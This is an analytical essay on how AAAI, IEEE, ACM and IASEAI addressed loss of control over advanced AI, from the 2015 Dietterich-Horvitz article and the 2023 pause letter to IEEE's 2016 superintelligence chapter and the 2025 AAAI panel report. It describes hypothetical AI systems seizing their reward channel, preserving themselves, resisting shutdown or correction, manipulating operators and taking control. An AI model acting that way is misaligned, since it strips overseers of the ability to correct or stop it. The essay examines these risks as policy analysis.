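Dietterich and Horvitz gave one technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. Computational complexity, the amount of time and memory needed to solve a problem, limits what any algorithm for learning or reasoning can do, and they thought runaway self-improvement conflicted with those limits. They acknowledged that nobody had explored the question formally, and that systems that redesign themselves might still make significant jumps in ability.

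The argument is a better reason to doubt endless improvement than to doubt that machines could far surpass people. Human brains face the same limits, and nothing in complexity theory implies that those limits are near human ability. In the video that accompanied *Rise of Concerns about AI* in Communications of the ACM, Dietterich added that there was no reason to expect a threshold beyond which intelligence would suddenly take off. He thought people had borrowed the idea from nuclear physics, as if enough "smartonium" in one place would set off a chain reaction. That counts against a sudden jump in intelligence, but people could also lose control gradually.

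Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that an autonomous system with access to weapons, a large part of the world's financial markets, or machines that synthesise biological molecules could be especially dangerous without careful oversight and failsafes. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent", so even a reader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has grounds to worry about catastrophe.

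The AAAI presidents concluded that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control of AI "via any pathway", even if they judged the risk very small and remote. The presidents considered near-term problems more important. If deeper study found a significant risk, scientists would have to develop safety practices to remove or reduce it.

The 2009 panel wanted to tell outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were. In October 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz still noted that the alarm came mostly from outside computer science, but they treated it as a reason for research and called for a "two-way channel" with the public. They were not much more worried than the panel, but they no longer recommended reassuring people before the research was done.

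### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had held a meeting of AI experts in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The resulting open letter was mostly upbeat, as Bloomberg Law's *HILL TECH & CYBER BRIEFING* (2023) noted when the institute published a much darker one eight years later.

That second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on 29 March. Alabama Public Radio's *An open letter signed by tech leaders, researchers proposes delaying AI development* (2023), an interview broadcast that day, reported more than a thousand signatories. By 5 May there were 27,565.

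The signatories argued that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and that nobody was doing the planning such a technology required. They asked whether people should automate all jobs, create nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humanity, let machines flood the media with propaganda, or "risk loss of control of our civilization".

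They wanted every company to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* that the request applied to very few developers and would not affect products already on sale. The letter cites as precedents human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

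The companies concerned said little at first, according to *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023), but critics said a good deal. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, Sarah Myers West argued that focusing on hypothetical risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement people needed immediately. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of language models, is cited in the pause letter's first footnote. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that its authors accused the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, of "fearmongering and AI hype".

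### The AAAI leaders' letter

The letter on AAAI's website is undated, but its signatories released it in early April 2023, days after the pause letter became public. The National CIO Review's *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* dates it to March, perhaps because it confuses the two letters, and also attributes a warning to AAAI itself. The nineteen leaders offer a "balanced perspective" without mentioning the pause letter or a moratorium, but the timing strongly suggests that they were responding to that letter.

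They begin with benefits, such as cancer screening, weather prediction and the discovery of protein structures. They list five concerns in a single sentence: AI systems may make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, give bad actors new tools, and affect jobs.

| | Pause letter | AAAI leaders' letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to companies | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Give university researchers access to models, resources and expertise; share information on safety, reliability and fairness |
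| Requests to governments | Impose a moratorium if companies will not stop; create AI regulators; track large computing resources; make developers liable for harm; fund safety research | Fund research on large models and on AI's wider effects; encourage risk assessment; regulate applications; thwart criminal uses |
| Requests to researchers | Help write shared safety protocols during the pause | Expand work on safety, ethics and effects on society; reward strong work on these subjects; give them a place at the main conferences |

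The letter does not mention extinction, loss of control, superintelligence or AGI. Its closest reference is to conferences and workshops that study "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI on people and society". "Longer-term effects" could mean human extinction or a slow change in the job market. Dietterich and Horvitz signed the letter, although they had explicitly discussed loss of control eight years earlier, when AI was far weaker.

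They asked governments to regulate *applications*, through rules that take effect when someone uses AI for a purpose such as diagnosing patients or screening job candidates. The pause letter called for restrictions on training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. Rules that covered only applications might not reach a system that did serious harm while its developer was still testing it.

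### The case for a single list

The nineteen signatories disagreed about catastrophic risk but needed a text that all of them could sign. Bart Selman had signed the pause letter. Horvitz signed the extinction statement that May, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say*. In July, Dietterich told AIhub (2023), a website about AI research, that talk of existential threats was a distraction from more immediate ones. The letter would probably have lost signatures if it had either named extinction as a risk or dismissed it.

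Agreement at this level still has practical value. A monitor that detects when a car misreads its instructions could lead to one that detects when a far more capable system does. University researchers with access to a company's models can study bias and also look for dangerous abilities. People can start this work without agreeing on the chance of extinction. CSET pointed out that even the 2023 pause letter and its critics both called for more regulation and better ways to identify AI-generated material, and that both raised concerns about intensifying competition.

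Horvitz gave an example of this approach. In August 2022 he was studying an early version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft, and what he saw led him to ask permission to show the confidential model to experts from many disciplines. *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) reports that the project produced a collection of essays on how people might best use the new capabilities. His request gave outside experts early access to the model without requiring a halt.

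Most of the signatories were academics, so their requests for research money and access to models suited their own interests. Dietterich was suspicious of the other side's motives. He told AIhub that the pause letter and the extinction statement were "exactly like fundraising letters", because the organisations behind them depended on donors who feared existential threats. He exempted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, whose concern he thought genuine.

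### Differences in severity

Giving each risk one clause in a list makes the risks look comparable when they aren't. A biased hiring tool harms the people it rejects, but someone can detect the bias, compensate those people and fix the tool. Developers usually release a system and repair it after it fails, which suits errors, bias and much misuse. That approach cannot work if people permanently lose control of AI, because nobody could use the experience to do better next time. The presidents put every risk under one research programme, which made it easy to overlook that some risks need precautions before the first failure.

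The Center for AI Safety had a similar worry when it kept its extinction statement to one sentence. Good Morning America quoted its explanation that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. A longer statement covering more risks would have made that harder.

IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* makes a harsher charge, that AI researchers had mostly met the question with denial. One of its examples is the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. The charge would be unfair to the 2015 article, which gave a serious reason for doubt and asked for research that might overturn it, but it is less unfair to the 2023 letter, which did not address the question.

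One reply, based on Dietterich's remarks to AIhub, is that nobody knows how to rank these risks. He said that climate change and synthetic biology might also be existential threats and that he could not tell which was more likely. But scientists can rank risks by severity without knowing their probabilities, for example by saying which outcomes would be irreversible.

He also admitted he was "stunned" that he hadn't foreseen the deepfakes and cybersecurity problems that would follow once machines could pass for people. Yet in 2014 he had told GiveWell about malware that could imitate users and bots that could spread misinformation. He had nearly predicted the problem, but the field was still unprepared when it arrived. This weakens the case for relying on research alone, since putting a risk on a research agenda evidently does not guarantee that anyone will be ready for it.

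The 2024 list of ten priorities by Horvitz and colleagues is a better reply to the severity objection, because it gives catastrophe its own entry and remedies. The objection therefore applies to how the nineteen wrote their list, not to every list that mixes large and small risks.

Timing is a harder problem for the presidents' approach. The pause letter depends on the claim that companies are building systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. The nineteen did not dispute this, and Horvitz wrote in his 2024 essay that capabilities were emerging "faster than our understanding of their underlying principles". If that is right, research will reduce the danger only by catching up, and neither the 2015 article nor the 2023 letter contains a plan in case it doesn't. The law that Horvitz and his colleagues proposed in 2024 would supply part of one, because a developer that could not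 show due diligence would have to keep its system off the market, though it could continue training the system.

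## Advanced AI in the guidance of IEEE, ACM and a new safety association

In their letter, the AAAI leaders addressed governments, companies and fellow researchers in general terms. IEEE and ACM also write guidance for the people who build AI systems, who need more detail. IEEE went furthest in 2016, when it published a draft chapter on the safety of superintelligent machines, but it left the chapter out of the final edition in 2019.

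### The superintelligence chapter of 2016

IEEE launched its Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in April 2016. IEEE wrote in a background note that the initiative aimed to move beyond "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology, "diminishing fear in the process".

IEEE released the initiative's first product, a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, for public comment in December 2016. More than a hundred people contributed to it. Its eight chapters cover subjects such as privacy, law and autonomous weapons, and the fourth is about the "safety and beneficence" of AGI and artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

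Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee responsible for this chapter. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, according to biographies from the Future of Life Institute (2019), where Mallah worked. No one from their camp had been on the AAAI panel of 2009, but people from it were now drafting guidance under IEEE's name.

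The committee defined AGI loosely, as future "highly capable" AI. It thought such systems might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and that a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed". It gave no date or probability and did not mention extinction. The chapter covers four issues, two technical and two general.

The committee's first claim was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems grow more capable and autonomous. An AI system pursues an objective function, a formula that scores how well it is doing, and a badly written one can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The system might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, try dangerous actions in order to learn, or fail when the world stops resembling its training data. The committee also cited an argument by Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro that a sufficiently capable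 system will by default try to acquire resources and preserve itself, because both help with almost any goal.

The committee asked research teams to put much more effort into safety as capabilities grew, and set them five goals.

| Goal | What teams should do |
| --- | --- |
| Research on known problems | Study specific failures, such as those above, before systems are capable enough for them to matter |
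| Transparency | Build and share tools that show how a system reasons, and understand it well enough to know it will stay safe if its abilities jump or its surroundings change |
| Safe testing | Develop potentially unsafe systems in secure environments, or "boxes" |
| Graceful failure | Make systems fail safely when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or a sudden gain in their own abilities |
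| Corrigibility | Make systems that let their operators shut them down or modify them, and that help with this or at least do not resist |

The last goal amounts to preventing loss of control. The committee never used that phrase, but it addressed the problem more directly than the 2023 AAAI letter did.

The second technical issue was that engineers may be unable to add safety to a system late in its development. The committee compared this to re-engineering a human brain, a product of natural selection's trial and error, so that it could be trusted with unchecked power. That would be very hard, and the committee thought AI built by brute force might be similarly hard to fix. It recommended that teams choose, from the start, a development method likely to produce a system they could align.

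Its second example came from the C programming language. C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory but made programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, in which excess data overwrites neighbouring memory and can let an attacker take over. Decades later, buffer overflows were still among the most damaging software flaws.

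The committee wanted systems to be "safe by design", so that if everything went to plan the other precautions would be unnecessary. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators isn't safe by design, even if restrictions on its actions prevent the manipulation. The committee still wanted teams to use boxes, monitors and tripwires, but as a backup. Safety by design is a stricter test than Dietterich and Horvitz's suggestion of a monitor that intervenes when a system departs from its designer's intentions.

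AI companies mostly went against the committee's advice. They built their language models by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps to reduce its errors. The committee had listed gradient descent among the trial-and-error methods, and nobody fully understands the resulting networks. The advice may have been sound, but the committee did not have a method to offer that was both easy to align and competitive.

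The committee noted that researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work and might face unfamiliar moral questions, including whether some AI systems matter morally in themselves. It recommended that every organisation trying to build very capable systems set up a review board of impartial experts and involve it from the start of each project. Events agreed in advance would trigger a special review: a system greatly exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly, or failing to accept correction.

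Setting the triggers in advance is the best part of this proposal, because a team that has just had a breakthrough is badly placed to judge whether the breakthrough is alarming. But the committee did not say that a board should have the power to stop a project, and it presented boards partly as a way to protect companies from legal liability and reputational damage.

The committee also wanted designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This goal conflicts somewhat with corrigibility, because if a system lets its operators modify it at will, a good outcome depends heavily on who the operators are. Hibbard raised this worry in 2010. The committee did not discuss the conflict.

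**Openness and the common good.** The fourth issue was the scale of the possible effects. The committee asked researchers to share safety work across companies and borders, and institutions to let staff warn the wider field, without fear of retribution, if their lab was falling behind on safety. It was less sure about publishing other results, because the risks of disclosure might outweigh the benefits. It also urged developers to adopt Bostrom's "common good principle", under which anyone who builds superintelligence should do it for everyone's benefit, guided by ethical ideals that most people share.

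### The 2017 draft and its critics

IEEE released a second draft in December 2017, after the initiative had received over two hundred pages of comments on the first. The second draft added five chapters and kept the one on superintelligence, but with a more doubtful title that described AGI as "alleged". IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the draft lists the subject under "future technology concerns", along with autonomous weapons, emotional machines and mixed reality.

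The 2017 summary also attributes to "some theories" a claim that the 2016 committee had stated outright, that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems improve. But the new wording goes further in places. It describes such behaviour as increasingly "difficult to correct", which is close to loss of control, and calls it likely that not all AGI-level designs can be aligned with human interests. IEEE's volunteers therefore retreated less than the word "alleged" alone would suggest.

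The published comments on this second draft, IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, include submissions from Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a retired head of nuclear reactor safety research, and more than a dozen teams of engineering students from the University of Virginia.

In one comment, Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, asked for a section on the ethics of how people depict AI. Citing experience from sustainability campaigns, she wrote that "fear mongering does not work" and called for an end to "the imagery of men and robots taking over". She was not attacking the superintelligence chapter or accusing the committee of exaggerating the danger. She also asked the initiative to spell out what engineers would refuse to do.

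Other commenters raised more technical difficulties. Emil Vlad, a Canadian engineer, doubted that anyone could make the most advanced systems intelligible, because people use AI for problems too complex for them to solve. He also pointed out that switching a machine off isn't always safe. An aircraft's flight management system, for example, has to keep working in some reduced form because a complete stop could cause an accident. These remarks bear on two of the superintelligence chapter's five goals, transparency and corrigibility, though they weren't aimed at that chapter. An operator who depends on an AI system to run a hospital or a power grid may be able to shut it down, but not safely.

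Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, objected to trusting any industry to regulate itself. He listed banking, car manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and tobacco as industries that had failed to do so, and wanted checks by unbiased third parties. His objection applies with some force to review boards that AI companies appoint for themselves.

### The chapter disappears

The initiative had planned for its committees to vote on which "candidate recommendations" would become full recommendations in the final version. That version, the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, was published as a white paper on 31 March 2019 (IEEE, 2019). It omits the superintelligence chapter, and none of its eleven chapters is about AGI or superintelligence.

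According to the acknowledgements, chapters from the committees on superintelligence, autonomous weapons and extended reality were missing "for timing reasons". The editors thanked Bourgon and Mallah for their leadership and wrote that the three chapters might appear later in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere, once their review was complete and IEEE had accepted them.

There is no strong reason to doubt this explanation. If IEEE had wanted to suppress a controversial subject, it would hardly have dropped a chapter on virtual and augmented reality as well, or advertised the omission. But two of the three late chapters were on the most contentious subjects in the project, and such chapters probably take longer to get through a consensus-based review. Disagreement may therefore have been part of the cause even if the explanation is true.

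The finished edition mentions the subject only briefly. It lists "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being" among the concerns people had raised, and calls on governments and industry to identify decisions that nobody should ever delegate to machines. Engineers could apply its principles of transparency, competence and awareness of misuse to very advanced AI. But the edition dropped the specific advice on self-improvement, corrigibility and safe testing, a few years before companies began releasing far more general systems.

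None of the editions was an official IEEE position, since volunteers wrote each one and the 2017 and 2019 texts carry disclaimers. IEEE neither adopted nor rejected the chapter's view of superintelligence.

### IEEE since ChatGPT

The Global Initiative relaunched after its executive committee agreed on a new programme in 2023. On the programme's web page, IEEE promises a "Safety First Principle", possible standards for generative AI, practical toolkits and a community of "AI Safety Champions". It also plans a report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", which would argue for designing systems to be safe from the outset instead of managing their risks afterwards.

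This is recognisably the 2016 committee's idea of "safe by design", without the danger that prompted it. The only harm the page describes at length is disinformation, and it doesn't mention AGI or loss of control. Engineers who wanted to put safety first would have to decide for themselves whether that included guarding against a system that might resist shutdown.

Other parts of the 2016 project did lead to standards work. By the end of 2017, the initiative had inspired eleven standards projects, including one on transparency and P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe standard addresses part of the control problem, but it will help less with a system that has an incentive to get around the safeguard.

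In a formal position statement that its board adopted in November 2023, IEEE-USA asked the American government for a framework that would prevent "controversies, critical failures, and even the loss of life without hampering innovation". Loss of life is the most severe harm in the statement, which does not mention AGI, loss of control or extinction.

Some of its requests would still help reduce catastrophic risk. The board wanted any AI system likely to harm individuals or society to be properly vetted, whatever its use, and wanted developers to be liable for harm. It asked how governments should handle open-source AI when free access might spread dangerous capabilities at scale. It also called for ways to detect features of an AI system that could cause existing tests to "misinform decision makers or the public about the risk of system deployment". That last request is unusually far-sighted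 for a policy statement, because a falsely reassuring test is one of the most likely reasons a developer would release a dangerous system in good faith.

The statement's definition of AI is less helpful. It covers machines that act on "human-defined objectives", so it barely allows for a system that pursues something other than what people meant. The 2016 chapter began with that possibility.

Earlier in 2023, IEEE-USA suggested in a filing to the government that certain high-risk systems should need registration and a licence to ensure that they met specific standards before deployment. The board's November statement includes no licensing requirement.

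### ACM's duty to reassess or withhold

ACM begins with the conduct of individual professionals. In its 2018 code of ethics, it asks members to take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If a system's "future risks cannot be reliably predicted", it needs "frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use" or it "should not be deployed".

This rule fits advanced AI better than most rules from computing societies. Developers of the most capable models routinely discover abilities they had not predicted, so the duty applies to those models whether or not they count as AGI. It also rightly makes uncertainty about a system a reason for caution, even without proof of danger.

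The rule's weakness is that it lets a company choose to release a system and check it often, which does little to prevent a failure that people can't recover from. The rule also concerns deployment, and a developer could lose control of a system before then. Other parts of the code partly address this, since members must report signs of risk and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The code does not mention loss of control or extinction.

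ACM used stronger language after generative AI arrived. In mid-2023 its Technology Policy Council issued principles for such systems, warning that they could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding it would probably not be enough. Because this was an official statement from an authorised body, ACM went further on severity than nineteen AAAI leaders did in their letter that April or IEEE-USA's board did that November.

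It is less clear what the council meant by "catastrophic." Four of its eight principles were specific to generative AI: limits on deployment and use, ownership, personal control over data, and correctability. The other four, adapted from earlier ACM work on algorithms, covered transparency, auditing, environmental impact, and security and privacy. Under the first principle, a high-risk system should operate only with adequate safeguards, including a human in the loop, and broad agreement that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Developers of most current AI products would struggle to show that they had met this condition.

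Correctability has little in common with the corrigibility in IEEE's 2016 draft, despite the similar name. ACM's council wanted providers to keep public repositories where people could record a system's errors and, optionally, correct them, whereas the IEEE committee wanted a machine that would let people turn it off. The introduction to ACM's eight principles warns of catastrophe, but none of the principles specifically addresses extinction or loss of control.

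### A society founded for the cause

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) aims to ensure that AI systems operate safely and ethically, through policy, research and community building. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had questioned the optimism of the 2016 AI100 report, led its founding. Its first executive director was Mark Nitzberg, Russell's colleague from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

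About 700 people attended the association's first conference, held at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6–7 February 2025. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers chose the date because heads of state and ministers were due in the city days later for the AI Action Summit, and the association issued a call to action for lawmakers before the summit. It held its second conference in February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters, also in Paris.

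As "safe and ethical" in its name suggests, the association tries to bring together researchers who worry about loss of control and those who work on bias, surveillance or labour. The two groups have often treated each other as a distraction, as they did over the pause letter. IASEAI can start from the view that safety is a pressing problem and argue about what to do, whereas the AAAI presidents had to write a single list that also suited people who doubted that view.

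People join ACM or IEEE for journals, conferences, professional standing or because an employer pays, not because of their opinions on AI catastrophe. When such a society takes a position, it has to win over members who doubt it, and may lose some if it fails. People join IASEAI because they already care about its cause, so it can speak sooner and more plainly, but outsiders learn less from the fact that it has spoken. IASEAI would be expected to warn about loss of control, but the same warning from the ACM Council would suggest that concern had spread well beyond the people who organise around it.

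IEEE let volunteers with a strong interest in superintelligence write its chapter on the subject, and they worked much like a small safety association inside a broad professional society. Their advice was specific and technically serious, but most IEEE members had never considered the question, and there is no sign that the chapter had much support within IEEE when it missed the deadline. IASEAI gives people like Bourgon and Mallah a place to publish without waiting for electrical engineers to agree, but it has no code of ethics that binds hundreds of thousands of practitioners and no established system for turning its advice into engineering standards.

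## What the 2025 AAAI panel report says about long-term risk

In March 2025, AAAI published its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. Stuart Russell, who led the founding of IASEAI, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. They explained why machines more capable than people might take control, and concluded that the world lacks the technical and regulatory means to deal with AI's ethical and safety risks. Loss of control gets much less attention in other chapters, one of which is mostly a warning against exaggerated claims about AI.

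### How the panel worked

Francesca Rossi and the 24 researchers she chose covered 17 topics, each in a chapter with one to three chairs. According to Underline's *The Future of AI Research*, fifteen more people contributed to particular chapters. Of those fifteen, Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research worked on the AGI chapter. None worked on the ethics and safety chapter, so Conitzer and Russell probably wrote most of it themselves, though the whole panel could comment on it.

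Most of the panel came from universities. The rest worked for IBM, Microsoft, Sony or the research institute SRI International, and nobody listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer. The members had decades of experience in AI, but most of them probably knew little about how the strongest models behaved before release. Eric Horvitz was an exception, because he had studied GPT-4 early at Microsoft.

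Rossi announced the report during AAAI's 2025 conference, according to Smith's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Every chapter has main takeaways, history, current trends, research challenges and a summary of the survey answers on its topic. Several chairs wrote their research challenges largely as questions, which made it easy to raise a problem without proposing how to address it.

Rossi wrote that the panel kept the text non-technical so that policymakers, funders and the media could read it. An article published by Naylor describes the panel's purpose as promoting responsible AI research and improving public understanding of AI. In her introduction, Rossi described fierce competition among companies and countries to lead in AI. She worried that it might restrict access to research and weaken global governance, but did not mention that developers in a race might release something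 dangerous.

### The argument about control

Conitzer and Russell presented a four-step argument for long-term concern as the view of a community that had "extrapolated into the future".

1. People find it hard to specify an objective correctly. Conitzer and Russell call this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat.
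2. An AI system with a badly specified objective will pursue that objective, and not what people meant by it.
3. Almost any objective gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, because it cannot finish a task after someone switches it off or when it runs out of means.
4. If the system is more capable than people, they will be unable to stop it.

The 2025 AAAI panel report calls it "very likely" that AI systems will end up with objectives that conflict with people's. It also quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

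Thomas Dietterich and Horvitz had covered the first two steps in 2015 with their example of the speeding self-driving car. Conitzer and Russell added a reason why the car might keep the passenger from reaching the brake.

The 2025 AAAI panel report overstates the third step of the argument by calling self-preservation and resource acquisition "logical necessities". A system that answers one question and then stops has little to gain from staying switched on. The incentive also can't affect a system's behaviour unless the system has some understanding that people can shut it down. IEEE's 2016 committee more carefully described a default tendency of sufficiently capable systems. This weaker claim is enough for the argument because companies want AI that can work on long, open-ended tasks, where survival and resources help most.

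The fourth step has the least support. Conitzer and Russell described machines taking control as the "obvious consequence" of making them more capable than humans. But people could limit such a machine's access to other computers, use simpler and better understood systems to watch it, or train it to accept correction. Each of these defences might fail, but a sceptical reader would want to know why, and the chapter does not discuss them at this point. It later raises monitoring and "failsafe AI" as subjects for research.

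Conitzer and Russell's strongest statement is that it would be morally wrong to build AI with "a significant chance of wiping out humanity". Few would dispute this, but people disagree about whether anyone is building such a system and how large a chance counts as significant. Conitzer and Russell did not take a position on either question, and they did not give a probability or a date.

In one sentence, the report also raises the possibility of a catastrophe that wouldn't require AI to turn against people. If AI could do nearly everything better than people, mass unemployment and a loss of purpose might lead to social dislocation and then to "systemic collapse".

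### Why AI researchers avoided the subject

According to Conitzer and Russell, AI researchers had learned from painful experience not to speculate. The field had overpromised several times, and each time a "winter" followed in which it lost funding and other computer scientists ridiculed it. Before deep learning succeeded, many machine learning researchers would not call their work artificial intelligence and preferred to stress its statistical rigour. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took up questions about the distant future instead.

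This history weakens an argument from 2009, when Horvitz and Bart Selman attributed the sense of urgency to non-experts, which made it seem less credible. If Conitzer and Russell are right that experts had a professional habit of not discussing the question, most of the discussion was bound to come from outside the field, and the experts' silence was poor evidence that they had examined the danger and found it small. This doesn't show that the philosophers were right, since such a habit can suppress bad forecasts as well as good ones.

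Conitzer and Russell noted that a good number of leading academics had recently started signing statements such as the pause letter. Conitzer and Russell didn't say whether they agreed with the letter's call for a pause.

### Ethics and safety as one subject

Conitzer and Russell called it misleading to sort researchers into an "ethics" camp that works on present harms and a "safety" camp that works on future ones. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety problem today, and building something that might wipe out humanity would be an ethical failure. Their example of a problem that belongs to both subjects was recommendation systems that gradually lead users to believe conspiracy theories.

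Conitzer and Russell accepted that there were two communities and explained the hostility between them fairly. Some people who work on present harms suspect AI companies of talking up extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to distract from the damage those products are doing. Conitzer and Russell wondered whether a company benefits from telling the public that its technology will end humanity. They conceded that a sense of inevitability could discourage people from acting, and that immediate harms deserve attention. They added that the two communities had long worked together against lethal autonomous weapons.

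They also cited the creation of IASEAI as a sign of common interests, but did not mention that Russell, one of the people making the argument, had led it. A reader might therefore take IASEAI for independent evidence that the two communities were coming together.

The report also treats the two kinds of risk together because more capable AI makes both worse. Romance scammers now use AI to change their faces during live video calls. Deepfakes have become hard to tell from real recordings, and autonomous weapons "have arrived in force". Researchers generated designs for highly toxic molecules simply by flipping the sign in a system built to avoid toxicity, so that it sought toxicity instead. The man known as the Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to help plan his attack.

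These examples are good evidence that AI helps people do harm. The toxic molecules are also a warning about catastrophic misuse, although a poison must still be made and spread after it is designed. None of the examples involved an AI system escaping human control. To argue that this could happen, Conitzer and Russell relied on the four-step argument and the poor quality of existing alignment methods.

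### Missing safeguards and open questions

Conitzer and Russell were impressed by how far alignment had come. They described training a model to prefer answers that fit written principles, a technique Anthropic calls constitutional AI. Under one principle, the model should prefer the response most like what a peaceful, ethical and wise person such as Gandhi might say. Five years earlier, they wrote, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system this way. But they considered current approaches "extremely brittle" and seriously doubted that any of them was the right way to proceed.

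Conitzer and Russell listed among their main takeaways that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms" for AI's ethical and safety risks. Their remarks on alignment give some support to the claim about technical mechanisms, but the chapter has almost no support for the claim about regulatory ones. It mentions AI safety institutes and attempts at regulation without examining any law or saying what was missing from it.

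The 2025 AAAI panel report discusses remedies mostly through a long series of questions. It asks whether to check a system for safety just before release, throughout its design, or continuously once people are using it. It also asks whether anyone could formally prove that a system meets safety requirements, or whether this is "hopeless in the age of neural networks", and what might be early warning signs that AI systems are escaping human control.

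IEEE's volunteer committee had partly answered that last question in a 2016 draft, which listed events that should trigger a special review. Conitzer and Russell did not cite the draft, and the panel left the question open.

Other questions concern whose preferences an aligned system should serve. Conitzer and Russell defined alignment as ensuring that AI systems help bring about "futures that humans prefer". This raises the question of how to weigh the interests of everyone alive and of people who may exist later. A system might also satisfy human preferences by manipulating them until they were easier to satisfy. And a system that always helped its user would help users who wanted to hurt others. These problems would remain even if engineers completely solved the King Midas problem, because someone would still have to decide whose wishes the system should follow.

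Conitzer and Russell also asked who should do the research. Universities have no duty to shareholders, but they don't build the leading models and usually can't afford to. Partnerships with companies might give academics access to those models, but the two asked whether the conflict of interest would be too large. The 2023 letter from AAAI leaders had requested such access without mentioning the conflict.

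Conitzer and Russell came closest to discussing a restraint on development when they turned to ethics boards. Medical researchers need a board's approval before they experiment on people, but AI research has rarely gone through that kind of review. Conitzer and Russell asked whether it should, and whether training a model on the whole web should need approval. A board with the power to refuse could stop a dangerous project before anyone built the system. But they only raised the question, and did not recommend a pause, a licence, a limit on model size or any other restriction on development.

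It was reasonable to leave technical problems open, because nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe. The silence on restrictions is harder to justify. Conitzer and Russell say that building a system with a significant chance of killing everyone would be wrong, and that the means of preventing that outcome do not exist. If both are true, somebody should decide when developers ought to stop, but they leave readers to draw that conclusion.

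### Artificial general intelligence

The report has a chapter on AGI, but the panel had no settled definition of the term. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that the field had no formal definition of AGI and no agreed test for it. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi said that "different people mean different things" by the term. She added that if AGI implied replacing people, AI should augment human intelligence instead.

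*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) compared two definitions of AGI from AI executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described something smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI proposed any system that could turn $100,000 into $1 million. A machine might meet Suleyman's definition by trading well, even if it knew nothing about biology.

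Governments would find it difficult to write a rule that takes effect when AGI arrives if nobody could agree on whether AGI had arrived. But Conitzer and Russell's argument about control doesn't depend on the term "AGI". It applies to any system that has the wrong objective and is better than people at the skills needed to keep them from interfering, even if it is mediocre at many other things.

According to The Decoder, the panel also described the limits of AI in early 2025. Systems struggled to plan far ahead, could not keep learning after training, and lacked anything like human memory of particular events. They were also weak at reasoning about cause and effect and at dealing with the physical world. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, so this description is no longer a reliable guide to their limits.

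Each of these weaknesses also limits how much damage a system could do by itself. A machine that can't plan ahead or remember what it did yesterday would have trouble resisting its operators for long. Fixing these weaknesses will make AI more useful, but it will also remove some of the obstacles to loss of control. This is a reason to pursue the research in Conitzer and Russell's chapter at least as quickly as the research that would fix the weaknesses.

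About three-quarters of the people who answered the survey question on AGI doubted that companies could reach it by scaling up current approaches. Russell was also sceptical, criticising "the vast investments in scaling" in comments to New Scientist that TechSpot quoted. As he shows, someone can doubt the industry's main method and still take the danger seriously. If AGI needs a new method, the world may have more time to prepare, but safety techniques designed for today's language models might not work on the systems that replace them.

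Salvaggio drew a different lesson from the survey, arguing that the term AGI is so vague that companies can present almost any product as a step towards it, and that policymakers should concentrate on specific problems and consult the people affected. He also objected that much of the talk about alignment treats political disputes over values as technical problems. This is true of some of the field but only partly fair to Conitzer and Russell, who asked whose interests AI should serve and whether answering that required help from political scientists. They would probably agree with him that engineers can't settle the question alone.

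### Rodney Brooks on hype

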